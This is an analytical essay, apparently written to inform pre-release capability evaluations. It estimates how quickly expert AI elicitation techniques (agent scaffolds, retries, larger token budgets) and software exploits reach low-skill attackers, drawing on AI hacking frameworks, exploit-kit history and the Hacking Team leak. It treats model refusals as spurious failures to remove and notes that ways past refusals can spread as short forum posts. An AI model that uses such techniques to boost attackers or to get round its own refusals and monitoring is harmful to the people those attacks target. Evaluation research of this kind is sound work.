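# How quickly advanced AI elicitation techniques reach low-skill malicious actors

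## What is being estimated, and why evaluations need it

A capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something dangerous, or help a person do it, such as breaking into a company's network or producing a toxin. AI developers and government institutes run these tests, often before a model's release. The score depends both on the model and on how hard the testers work to get good performance from it. That work is called elicitation, and it covers everything people do to get the best performance from a trained model, including prompting, tools, agent software, repeated attempts, and light further training.

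Evaluators therefore have to choose how skilled an attacker to simulate. If they only ask plain questions in a chat window, they may miss what ordinary criminals will do with the same model six months later, once somebody has given them a better way to use it. Using a specialist team's best methods may instead show abilities that petty criminals do not yet have. The right choice depends on the quantity to be estimated, which is how long expert methods take to reach low-skill actors, meaning people who can run tools made by others but could not build them.

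Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation more strictly, as a test that produces a number the model's real-world performance on some measure of harm should not exceed. The evaluator picks the measure, builds a safer stand-in task, elicits the model's best performance on that task and extrapolates from the result. A team of testers takes the place of the attackers, so the number holds only if the team is at least as capable as they are. A hundred full-time contractors probably outmatch the world's lone-wolf terrorists, and when outsiders publish a better method, both groups can read it. But no team can stand in for everyone who will ever work on the problem, so Redwood Research suggests repeating the tests as methods improve. That works only while the model stays on its developer's servers. Anyone can download, run and alter the trained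 parameters of an open-weight model, and a bad result on a later test comes too late to recall the copies. For those models, someone has to forecast before release how long better elicitation methods will take to reach low-skill malicious actors.

### One task, attempted twice

A harmless exercise shows how much elicitation can matter. A tester sets up a practice website on an isolated computer and hides a secret word in a file that visitors should not be able to read. The model's task is to find the word. The site runs old software with a vulnerability, which *Windows of Vulnerability* (Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh, 2000) defines as a flaw in a product that could allow someone to violate its security policy. An exploit is the code or sequence of inputs that uses such a flaw to gain access. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about or has had no time to fix, or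 an exploit that relies on such a flaw.

First the tester asks in an ordinary chat window. The model has no access to the site, so it guesses incorrectly which software is running and offers general advice. The tester, who is playing a beginner, tries the advice and gets an error message they don't understand, so the result is a failure.

Then the tester puts the same model, unaltered, inside a scaffold, which is software that lets it plan, use tools, keep notes and retry. The scaffold passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the output, so the model can now read the software's version from the site itself, see why an attempt failed and change its approach. On the fourth attempt it reads the secret word. In ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026), Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike compares the model to a car's engine and the scaffold, which he calls the "harness", to the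 chassis and wheels.

Retries alone can raise a model's success rate substantially. If a single attempt succeeds one time in ten, then ten independent attempts succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The real gain is usually smaller, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes and its attempts are therefore rarely independent. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a guide from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, also lists prompts that break a task into parts, access to a command line, and groups of model copies that criticise one another's answers. The elicitation gap is the difference in one model's performance between ordinary use and expert elicitation. The institute cites research that puts the gains from elicitation on a par with those from a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

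A failed test is weak evidence that a model is harmless, because testers can rarely rule out that another prompt, tool or attempt would have worked. Goldstein and Sastry (2024) call this the capability elicitation problem in *The PPOu Framework*, and give "Take a deep breath" as an example of a prompt that raised performance. *The Elicitation Game*, a study of elicitation methods, notes that people have drawn hidden capabilities out of models "sometimes long after initial release".

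### Skill and ability

A person who installs the scaffold from the exercise can get the secret word without understanding any of the steps. In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) distinguishes skill, which is what a person understands, from ability, which is what a person can do with the tools available. He argues that the two words meant the same thing for most of human history and that computers changed this. In 1998, seven members of the hacker group L0pht told a US Senate committee that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. Some of that was bravado, but whatever ability they had came from their skill. The people whom hackers derided as "script kiddies" ran attack programs that others had written, and understood little about computers or security.

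Schneier made a version of this argument in a conference talk reported in *Strong Cryptography Can't Protect a Weak System* (Coffee, 1998). He held that an exotic attack is difficult only for the first person who uses it. Everyone after that runs the first attacker's script, much as a teenager can fire a pistol without knowing ballistics.

A script of that kind does one thing, and it stops working when the target differs from what its author expected. An AI attack framework, a ready-made scaffold for breaking into computer systems, is more flexible. *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* (Sabin, 2026) explains that the user supplies a target and an objective, and software agents plan the attack, look for ways in and change tactics when something fails. This flexibility weakens an objection that a reader posted beneath Schneier's essay, that a defence that keeps out one script kiddie keeps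 out all of them, so their number hardly matters. The objection is fair when a million people run an identical script, but weaker when the software varies its approach, although a system with no reachable flaw should still keep it out.

An attacker's skill still matters. Schneier acknowledges that AI systems all do better in the hands of skilled attackers. The AI Security Institute points out that malicious actors differ in their technical ability to apply elicitation techniques, their expertise in writing good prompts and judging the answers, and the computing power they can afford. A tool can supply much of the technique while its user still cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. An evaluation therefore needs an actor profile, which describes the attacker it assumes. One developer's safety policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), already ties elicitation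 effort to the resources of such actors.

### The three parts of the delay

The journey of a technique from experts to low-skill actors has three stretches, and each can be short or long for its own reasons. The private period runs from the technique's first use by experts to its publication, sale or leak. The adoption delay runs from that moment to the first recorded malicious use by anyone. The spread delay runs from first malicious use to common use by low-skill actors. Here is an invented case, a scaffold in which one copy of a model plans an intrusion and several others carry it out:

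| Invented date | Event | Stretch that ends here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2025 | A specialist team first uses the scaffold | |
| 1 September 2025 | A team member posts working code online | Private period: 6 months |
| 15 October 2025 | A security company records the first malicious use | Adoption delay: about 6 weeks |
| 15 July 2026 | Low-skill actors commonly use the scaffold | Spread delay: 9 months |

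The full delay is sixteen and a half months, but an evaluator needs to know only how much of it remains. Someone who tests a model on 1 December 2025 has seven and a half months before low-skill actors commonly have the scaffold. If the developer will withdraw the model by the spring, a test without the scaffold fairly represents what those actors can do with the model while it is in service. If the model is open-weight, people will still be running it in July, so the evaluator should test with the scaffold now, even though hardly any low-skill actors have it yet.

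Real cases are less clear-cut than the table. The start of the private period is usually hard to observe because, as Arbaugh and colleagues note about software flaws, the person who discovers one may never disclose it. Experts can also have good reasons to keep a technique scarce. *The NSA's New Risk Analysis*, by Schneier, describes a US National Security Agency (NSA) attack system that weighed the risks and benefits of each attack before choosing an exploit, and that might use a rare zero-day on a high-value target. Schneier (2001), in *Crypto-Gram*, points out that news of a flaw can circulate in the hacker underground before any announcement. Malicious use therefore sometimes comes before publication, which makes the adoption delay negative.

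The later dates are also hard to establish. The first *recorded* misuse may come well after the first misuse, which makes the measured adoption delay too long and the measured spread delay too short by the same amount. "Common use" also needs a threshold, and an analyst who sets it at ten low-skill users will report a much shorter spread delay than one who sets it at a thousand.

### How a technique travels

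Schneier wrote, in a line that Low (2015) reposted, "Today's NSA secrets become tomorrow's PhD theses and the next day's hacker tools." His example is packet injection, a way of breaking into computers by inserting data into their internet traffic. Schneier's *The Further Democratization of QUANTUM* lists who had the technique: the NSA, the Chinese government, customers of the Italian company Hacking Team, criminals, and individuals with hacker tools. The list shows how widely a secret technique can spread, but not how fast, because it gives no dates and several of these parties may have developed the method independently.

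Speed depends a good deal on the route, because each route leaves the recipient with different work to do. Publishing a technique as a paper excludes low-skill actors by definition, because readers have to build the program themselves. If a working program is published, users still have to install it, connect it to a model, find computing power and choose a target. Withdrawing a program after its release achieves little. The security company ThreatBook discontinued the open-source version of its AI testing tool CyberStrikeAI after attackers abused it, but independent copies remain available, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026).

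A leaked tool may come without a manual or support, and parts of it may depend on servers the new owner does not have. The first to benefit are likely to be people who can take it apart, and low-skill actors get it when somebody repackages it. Files leaked from Hacking Team in 2015 included working zero-day exploits. Bassill recounts in *Hacking Team* that at least one soon appeared in exploit kits, which are rented packages that automatically attack visitors' browsers using known flaws.

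Criminals who lack a technical skill can pay someone who has it. *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered* (Sanabria, 2026) describes how the two criminals behind the 2016 Uber breach hired a programmer to write a script that checked which leaked credentials opened private code repositories. The script found more than 100,000 that worked. The buyers had to know what to ask for and how to use the results, but not how to write the script. They used only two sets of credentials before their arrest, so by then they were limited by their own time, a limit that an automated agent eases.

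Renting a tool takes less money upfront and less knowledge throughout than buying one, because the owner maintains it. Exploit kits and ransomware as a service both follow this pattern. In the latter, developers supply ransomware to affiliates, who carry out the attacks and share the proceeds. Exploit kit customers still have to direct victims to the kit, and ransomware affiliates have to break into a network. Breaking in can take considerable skill, so renting a tool doesn't prove that an attacker is unskilled.

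The easiest route is through ordinary products. When an AI company builds planning, tool use and retries into its standard assistant, every subscriber gets the technique on the same day, and most never learn what it is called. Attackers still have to get past the product's refusals and the company's monitoring. They can also combine routes. AsiaOne's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike believes the suspect in a series of attacks on South Korean financial firms used ARTEX, a published AI attack framework from China, together with Claude Code, a commercial coding agent from Anthropic.

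### First use and common use

Public statements about the South Korean case describe how easy the AI tool is to use, and they may well be right, but they do not establish that beginners were using it. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the country's president, Lee Jae Myung, said AI now makes it possible to hack with ease "even without specialized skills". Meyers told ABC News that "now you only need the intent to be successful". CrowdStrike's suspect may be a 26-year-old in Guangdong province, but the suspect's age does not show how skilled they are.

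Some of ARTEX's early users were not beginners. *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) reports that Microsoft linked the tool to a campaign by Storm-0940, a hacking group aligned with the Chinese government and active since 2021. This is roughly what one should expect, because people who already break into networks for a living hear about new tools early, see what they are good for and can fix them when they fail. The first malicious use marks the end of the adoption delay, but it is not by itself evidence that low-skill actors have the technique. An estimate of how long the technique takes to reach them will be too short if it treats first use as that evidence.

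An old software flaw shows that the two events can happen months apart. In February 1996 Jennifer Myers posted details of a flaw in phf, a small program that came with popular web server software and let visitors search a staff directory. Arbaugh and colleagues tracked the resulting intrusions using reports to the CERT Coordination Center, a US clearing house for security incidents. A few intrusions came early. The first known attack script appeared in June, but intrusions rose sharply only from August, and they continued until November 1998. The flaw let an attacker run any command on the server, but the script only tried to download the password file, and most of the reported incidents involved nothing more. Arbaugh and colleagues took this as a sign that people were running the script without understanding it.

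They found the same order of events in the two other cases they studied, with automation, more than disclosure, setting off the wave of intrusions. A script followed disclosure by about four months for phf and about two months for a flaw in a widely used name server program, while for one mail server flaw the technical details and a script came out on the same day. The sample is biased because they picked the flaws with the most recorded incidents, so it shows how techniques spread when they do but not how many never spread.

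The phf intruders' inexperience showed in the steps they left undone. AI attack frameworks will make such clues scarcer because the software continues past the point where a beginner would have stopped, so a novice's intrusion may come to look much like an expert's. Investigators will have to judge skill from the evidence around the break-in, such as how the attacker set up the tool, what happened to the stolen data and how well the attacker hid.

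## Measuring how much expert elicitation adds to a model

How long expert elicitation methods take to spread matters only if they greatly improve a model's performance. If a model did nearly as well in a chat window as it did with a specialist team, evaluators could test it in a chat window and ignore the delay. The evaluator's first step is therefore to measure the difference, called the elicitation gap.

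The evaluator runs one model on one set of tasks at two levels of elicitation, first with what an ordinary user has and then with the best setup a specialist team can build, and subtracts the first success rate from the second. Evaluators usually measure the budget for a run in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and an elaborate scaffold tends to use a lot of them. If both setups run until they stop by themselves, the expert setup may score higher only because it ran for longer. With the same token limit on both, the difference comes from the setup, and the evaluator can vary the limit separately to see what a larger budget adds. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a comparison of security agents, favours varying the limit on the same recorded runs, by letting each run finish and then working out what the score would have been under a lower limit.

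### Success per attempt and over k attempts

Evaluators also have to decide how many tries the model gets. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. When each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

which is how ten attempts at 10% each come to about 65%. Nobody knows p in advance, so Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, estimate pass@k from repeated runs. They run a task n times, count the c successes and calculate

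pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n. The fraction is the share of those picks that contain only failures. Ten successes in 100 runs give a pass@10 of about 67%.

The simple formula can give badly wrong results when applied to an average over many tasks. Suppose a model succeeds 10% of the time on average across ten tasks. If it has a 10% chance on each task, ten attempts per task would solve six or seven of them. If it always solves one task and never solves the other nine, the extra attempts add nothing. Real models fall somewhere in between. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), a study from the non-profit Palisade Research, used InterCode-CTF, a set of high-school-level capture-the-flag exercises in which the contestant has to find a hidden piece of text. GPT-4 solved 47% of 85 exercises in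 one attempt and 62% in ten. If every exercise had had the same 47% chance of being solved, ten independent attempts would have solved more than 99% of them.

Attempts can also affect one another. An attacker can reset some targets, such as a copied file, as often as they like, but Wei and colleagues point out that a login page may lock the account after several failures. Against such a page, the attacker may get only one real try, so pass@1 is the relevant measure. If the software rewrites the prompt after each failure, later attempts depend on earlier ones, so the evaluator has to count successes directly instead of using the formula.

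Someone also has to recognise the attempt that worked. In hacking this is usually easy, because the attacker either gets in or doesn't. In other fields it can be the hard part. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the AI Security Institute (AISI) let models repeatedly answer questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Retries added 25 percentage points when the model received automatic feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9 points when it didn't.

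### What the earlier studies found

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made an early broad estimate of the gap. They collected published results and converted each gain into the extra training compute that would have produced the same improvement. If a model trained with compute C does as well with a technique as an unaided model trained with compute C′, the technique's compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. For example, Toolformer, a small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, beat GPT-3 on several tests. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those tests was more than 20.

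Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and the extra training they needed typically cost less than 1% of the original training run. These are rough numbers taken from other people's experiments, and each applies only to particular benchmarks. A calculator, for example, helps mainly with arithmetic. Davidson and colleagues left out the cost of human labour, which is probably the cost that matters most to someone who can't program.

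METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, tested GPT-4 at successive stages of elicitation (METR, 2024). The raw model, which OpenAI had not yet trained to follow instructions, succeeded on 5% of a mixed set of 195 tasks. OpenAI's further training raised that to 30%. METR then added better tools and prompts, and a second model that chose among eight candidate actions at every step. These additions raised the score to 38%, but the increase from 30% was not statistically significant. On these tasks, OpenAI had done most of the elicitation before releasing the model.

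Turtayev and colleagues found much more room for improvement. With the benchmark's standard agent, GPT-4o solved 26 of the 85 exercises in one attempt and 43 within ten attempts. They then had the model write down its reasoning before each action and make a plan partway through, gave it 30 turns instead of 10, and installed more tools. This version solved 79 exercises within five attempts. Their best result, 81 exercises (95%), used a second, stronger model for planning. Earlier teams had reported 29%, 40% and 72% on the benchmark, though some used other models and the sets of exercises differed slightly. The methods were all well known, and the work took weeks.

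Wei and colleagues' main finding is that such an improvement can cost very little. They assume an attacker with an open-weight model, no outside help, and eight hours on an H100, a data-centre chip. Those eight hours cost less than $36. The model solved 58% of 36 InterCode exercises on the first attempt. They tried five ways of improving on this: allowing more attempts, allowing more turns per attempt, rewriting the prompt after each failure, training the model on its own successes, and having it redesign its own scaffold. Rewriting the prompt worked best. Within the budget, it raised the success rate by more than 40% relative to the baseline, to at least 81%, although some of that gain comes from having more than one attempt.

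Wei and colleagues argue that less sophisticated attackers could benefit, since the model improves itself without an expert. Money is not an obstacle. But experienced researchers wrote the software that ran the self-improvement loop, and low-skill actors would need somebody to package it for them.

### What scaffolds and budgets add to current models

For programming work, a better scaffold now seems to add less than it did. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites an earlier study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, solved 33% of the real software repairs in SWE-bench Verified with light elicitation and 62% with heavy elicitation. *Harness Engineering* (2026) reports that by 2026 a leading model could reach about 74% with a deliberately minimal scaffold. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found that changing the scaffold around a model moved its success rate by no more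 than 8 points but changed the number of tokens per solved task up to 40-fold, which suggests that a poor scaffold mostly wastes money.

Results for commercial products are similar. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents with the simple general-purpose scaffolds that METR uses in its own tests. Neither product performed detectably better than those scaffolds with the models tested, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

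Outside programming, the results are less consistent. Starace ran five current models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that involve browsing and reading files. On the harder questions, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's score by 28 points and GPT-5.5's by about 6. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold, but the results did not support this. The 28-point difference excludes runs that a software fault spoiled, and counting those runs as failures reduces it to 14. Starace had also switched off the models' built-in reasoning, which probably made the planning scaffolds more helpful.

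In hacking, *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026) tested one model with different scaffolds on 33 capture-the-flag exercises. The best single scaffold solved 15, and several scaffolds that shared their findings solved 19. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) makes the larger claim that going from a bare model to an agent matters more than a whole model generation. That may well be right, but ordinary users no longer have just a bare model. Having any scaffold at all makes an enormous difference, but the further gain from an excellent one is often modest, which explains much of the apparent conflict between the two papers.

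By contrast, the gain from a larger token budget has grown. In METR's 2024 tests, the agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens per task. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* described tests with the security company Irregular in which about 8% of AISI's hacking tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Older models had tended to lose track of their work or fail to recover from a mistake, so a larger budget helped them little. Models released from November 2025 onwards could use the extra tokens. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found that one of these models was still improving at 100 million tokens in an attack on a simulated company network.

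AISI also expresses the effect as a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million lifts the best models' horizon on hacking tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. The horizon rises because longer tasks take more tokens (thousands for a minute of human work, millions for an hour), so a low limit cuts them off first. The increase is hard to doubt, but the 14-hour figure is shaky because the longest task in the suite took 12 hours, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and only six took eight or more.

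More budget does not help everywhere. McFadyen and colleagues raised the limit on five benchmarks from the one that published tests typically use:

| Benchmark | Typical limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
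| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two software benchmarks gained little partly because their usual limits are already generous. HealthBench gained almost nothing from a budget 600 times as large. But on AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. The effect varies even within security. In *Beyond Success Rate*, extra budget helped agents carry out attacks but not investigate them.

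So the gap has not clearly shrunk. For current models, a good part of it now comes from budget and run length rather than clever design. Somebody has to publish, sell or leak a scaffold before others can use it, whereas anyone with a payment card can buy tokens. AISI's runs at 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average and never more than $60. A petty criminal can afford that, although the total grows with the number of targets and failures. The cost per success is also falling. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model's successful runs cost substantially less than those of GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming the same price per token.

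### When a technique becomes a default

Step-by-step reasoning is the clearest example of a technique that developers have built into ordinary products. In January 2022, researchers at Google described chain-of-thought prompting, or asking a model to reason through a problem before it answers. Davidson and colleagues estimated that it improved results on many benchmarks as much as increasing training compute more than ninefold would. It took only a sentence in the prompt, but the user had to know about it. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, which it had trained to reason at length without being asked. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with R1, an open-weight reasoning model that people could also use for free in DeepSeek's chat app. Three years after the technique was published, people could therefore benefit from it without paying or knowing about it. The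 built-in version also worked better, because training a model to reason is more effective than asking it to.

Agent scaffolds took a similar path. Researchers published ReAct, a simple loop in which the model reasons, acts and reads the result, in October 2022. By 2023 anyone could download an open-source agent such as AutoGPT, but METR found that AutoGPT did noticeably worse than METR's own basic agent with the same model. By April 2025 METR was trying out Claude Code, a commercial product built around the same kind of loop. Early in 2026, Towards AI's *Opus 4.6 and Codex 5.3 Ship Minutes Apart* reported that Anthropic had developed Claude Code into Cowork, a product for people who don't write software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* advertises a model that can install and test software and troubleshoot what it sees on the screen.

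That is about two and a half years from publication to a paid product for programmers, and more than three years to a paid product for everybody else. Two cases are too few for a reliable average, and both are on the list because they succeeded. Many techniques never become defaults, and criminals may get hold of a useful technique long before it becomes one.

Once a technique becomes a product's default, it reaches users with almost no further delay. METR's null result from February 2026 suggests that a subscriber to a coding agent already has roughly what METR's own staff get from their scaffolds, at least for software tasks. Open-weight models have their own delay, but for commercial products the scaffold is no longer an advantage that only experts have. An evaluator who still uses a 2023 chat window to represent the ordinary user will therefore overestimate how much expert elicitation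 adds.

### How the measurement goes wrong

A weak baseline makes the gap look too large. The standard agent in the Palisade study allowed ten turns and showed the model only the first 500 characters of any output. Turtayev and colleagues noticed that agents often found the hidden text and then ran out of turns before they could submit it. Some of the rise from 26 exercises to 79 therefore came from fixing a faulty test, and an ordinary user with a working product would never have had that fault. Errors on the expert side, such as the spoiled runs in Starace's experiment, make the gap look too small. Readers often can't check for either problem because, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), published claims about what a model can do typically leave out how the testers elicited it.

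Tuning on the test tasks also inflates the gap. If a team adjusts its scaffold until the score on a set of exercises stops rising, some of the adjustments will fit only those exercises. In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024) recommends developing the scaffold on one set of tasks and measuring it on another, and treats a much higher score on the development set as a warning sign. Wei and colleagues did this, with 54 exercises for development and 36 for testing. Turtayev and colleagues improved their agent on the same exercises that produced its score, so their 95% is probably somewhat too high. They also suspected that the models had seen some of the answers in training, so they told an agent to submit answers without solving anything. It got nine right, seven of them within a turn or two, but that may only mean that the exercises were easy, so the check was inconclusive.

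The last mistake is to treat a refusal as inability. METR's guidelines distinguish real failures, such as misunderstanding a technical concept, from spurious ones that a little training or a small change to the software would remove. Refusals are spurious in this sense, and so is stopping to wait for a confirmation that will never come. Another spurious failure, which METR saw from GPT-5 in Codex, is ending a run by offering further help to a user who isn't there. The evaluator should fix such failures and run the task again, or count the run as a success. METR described its categories as informed guesses that it had not yet tested, but evaluators would find it hard to work without the distinction.

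Refusals distort the gap especially when only one of the two setups has them. Suppose the ordinary setup solves 20 of 100 tasks and refuses 30 others, while the expert setup removes the refusals and solves 60, an apparent gap of 40 points. If the ordinary setup would have solved 15 of the tasks it refused, only 25 points come from better technique and 15 come from getting past the refusals. An evaluator should report the two parts separately, because better techniques and ways past refusals can reach low-skill actors at very different speeds. A better technique may need a whole scaffold, while a way past a refusal can be a single paragraph copied from a forum, and some users will switch to a model that doesn't refuse.

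## How fast new exploits reached exploit kits

Criminals have had AI elicitation methods for only a few years, too short a time to show reliably how they spread. Exploits have a longer history. From about 2006, exploit kits gave working exploits to people who could not have written them. Researchers have since read the kits' source code, joined a forum where people traded them, and counted the attacks.

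### What a renter paid for

An exploit kit was a web application, typically a few thousand lines of code, that its developer stocked with exploits and rented out. The renter supplied the payload, the program they wanted to install on victims' computers, such as ransomware or a password stealer. Renters often bought web traffic from people who directed victims to the kit by hacking legitimate websites, placing malicious adverts or sending spam.

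Trend Micro's *Exploit Kits* divides an attack into four stages: contact, redirect, exploit and infect. A person opens a hacked page, and hidden code on the page sends their browser to the kit's server. The kit checks the versions of the browser, operating system and plug-ins, and selects an exploit that matches them. If the exploit works, the computer downloads and runs the payload, usually without the victim noticing. Whoever is renting the kit follows the results on a management console.

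Exploit kit developers kept working for as long as the customer paid. *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (Allodi, 2017) describes developers who added new exploits, disguised old ones so that antivirus programs would not recognise them, and supplied the web traffic.

### From MPack to Angler

MPack, a Russian kit that appeared at the end of 2006, sold for $500 to $1,000. Buyers ran it on their own servers and paid extra for new exploits. *Exploit kit explosion* (Davis, 2010) describes a competitive market a few years later, in which kits such as Eleonore, Fragus and Neosploit cost a few hundred dollars or more. Blackhole, which appeared in 2010, helped make renting normal. A year's licence cost $1,500, and customers who didn't want to run a server could rent the developer's for about $500 a month.

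Russian police arrested Blackhole's developer, known as Paunch, in October 2013, and a court later sentenced him to seven years. Without updates, the kit soon lost its customers to rivals, and Angler became the most successful of them. Angler disappeared in June 2016, days after Russian authorities arrested about 50 people over bank thefts that used malware called Lurk. The security company Kaspersky later concluded that the Lurk gang had also run Angler.

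Other kits continued at a smaller scale because the browser plug-ins they attacked, such as Java and Flash, were going out of use. In the market that Allodi studied, Java exploits fell sharply after 2013, when browsers began to block plug-ins and Java tightened its default security settings.

### The Hacking Team leak

One of the fastest recorded cases followed the Hacking Team leak, which exposed a zero-day exploit for an Adobe Flash flaw, CVE-2015-5119. Patricia, of the security company F-Secure, tracked its subsequent use in exploit kits in *Hacking Team 0-day Flash Wave with Exploit Kits*. The first date in the table comes from Trend Micro's *The Hacking Team Leak, Zero-Days, Patches, and More Zero-Days*.

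| Date in 2015 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 July | Attacks in South Korea and Japan that Trend Micro later tied to the flaw |
| 5 July | The leak becomes public |
| 6 July | F-Secure's count of Flash exploits starts to rise |
| 7 July | Adobe publishes a security advisory |
| 8 July | Adobe releases a patch |
| About 10 July | The count starts to fall |

Six kits adopted the exploit, including Angler, Neutrino and Nuclear. SecurityWeek reported that these three had it before the patch came out, and that the payloads included CryptoWall ransomware. Security Affairs' *Hacking Team exploits in the wild* quotes one observer who said integration into kits was "a matter of hours". It also quotes the security company Malwarebytes, which thought Hacking Team's detailed instructions might explain the speed.

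Measured from the leak, the adoption delay was about a day. If the attacks of 1 July used the same exploit, perhaps because a Hacking Team customer launched them, the delay was negative. People already renting one of the six kits got the exploit as soon as the kit's developer added it, so they had almost no spread delay either.

The leak exposed another Flash flaw, CVE-2015-5122, which became public on 10 July. A log of sightings in Zeus News (2015) shows the exploit in one kit by 11 July, in another on 22 July and in a kit called Spartan only in September. Spartan may have been new at the time, but the dates show that renters of different kits could get the same exploit weeks apart. Espionage groups also moved quickly. Moran and Koehl (2015), in *The Italian Connection*, traced both exploits to several independent groups.

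### The usual pace

Most exploits took much longer to reach the kits, and many never did. *Anatomy of Exploit Kits* (Kotov and Massacci, 2013) analysed the source code of more than 30 kits and found that they used very few vulnerabilities, and used them in a rather unsophisticated way.

Allodi was able to date the trade. After spending about six months building a credible false identity, Allodi gained access to a Russian forum, called RuMarket in the study to protect that identity, and analysed its trade from July 2010 to April 2017. Vendors there offered 89 exploits for 57 flaws in Microsoft, Adobe and Oracle software. They sold them in 38 packages, including six kits and 26 standalone products. The buyer of a standalone exploit had to add a payload and deliver the attack without a kit's help. Allodi counted the days from a flaw's public disclosure to the first appearance of an exploit for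 it on the market:

| | Kits | Standalone exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Median age of an exploit new to the market | 294 days | 75 days |
| Median price of a package | $400, for two to three weeks' rent | $3,000, to buy |
| Median number of exploits in a package | 7 | 1 |

Allodi suggests that kit developers may have picked out the most reliable standalone exploits for mass use. The medians are about seven months apart, which is at best a rough indication of how long an exploit took to get from skilled buyers to renters, because the two groups contain different exploits and each median is based on fewer than 30 of them.

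The 294 days include more than delay, because a developer launching a new kit can stock it with old exploits that still work. One exploit in the sample was almost five years old when it first appeared. Allodi also left out six exploits that developers had added to kits already on sale, because the forum gave no dates for them. A quick addition like the Hacking Team exploit would fall into that group, so the typical delay for a new exploit may have been shorter than 294 days.

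The age of newly offered exploits also fell by roughly 30% a year, but the median gap between new exploits for the same company's software was still about six months. The study covers a single market and excludes zero-days.

### Why attackers kept their old exploits

Suppose a kit receives 10,000 visitors a day, and its old exploit works on the 1,000 who haven't updated a plug-in for a long time. A new exploit for the same plug-in would work on 1,200 visitors, including those 1,000, so the developer would be paying for only 200 extra infections a day. The Hacking Team exploit, by contrast, was free, and until 8 July it worked even on visitors who had installed every update.

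Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, turn this reasoning into mathematics. They assume that writing or buying an exploit has a large fixed cost, that running it afterwards costs almost nothing, and that income falls as owners patch their computers. The attacker's best time to add a new exploit is then

T* = (1/δ) × log[C/r − (δ/(λ + δ)) × Δθ × N]

Here C is the cost of the new exploit and r is the revenue from one infected computer, so C/r is the number of infections that would pay for the exploit. N is the number of potential targets, and Δθ is the extra share of them that the new exploit can infect. Owners patch at rate λ, and the attacker discounts future income at rate δ. The wait is longer when the exploit is expensive and shorter when it adds many new targets. Using discount rates common in economics, Allodi and colleagues expected a wait of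 more than 100 days.

The researchers tested the model on attack records from more than a million computers running Symantec's security software, with up to three years of data for each. They paired attacks on similar computers and checked whether both used the same flaw. When the attacks were less than about 800 days apart, the later one was more likely to use the same flaw than a new one. At 1,000 days apart, about 20% of later attacks still used the same flaw. Allodi and Massacci (2015), in *The Work-Averse Attacker Model*, had earlier estimated that an exploit lasts two years before a new one replaces it.

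In the clearest exception, attackers used two flaws in the same version of Internet Explorer, disclosed 98 days apart, although the model predicts that one would be enough. The case still supports the theory because the published code for one exploit was a rearrangement of the code for the other with different variable names, so the extra exploit took almost no work.

These intervals describe attacks in aggregate because the records do not identify the attackers. They also do not prove that attackers were avoiding work, since the same pattern would appear if only a handful of people could write exploits. Allodi and colleagues think this unlikely because many sellers competed in the underground markets, but they cannot rule it out. Under either explanation, anything that makes exploits easier to write should shorten the intervals.

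The same logic probably applies to AI tools, at least in part. A criminal who can still break into enough networks with their current scaffold has little reason to learn a better one, even if it is free to download. They have more reason to switch when defenders secure the easy targets, or when the new scaffold works on targets that the old one could not reach.

### How long exploits stay private

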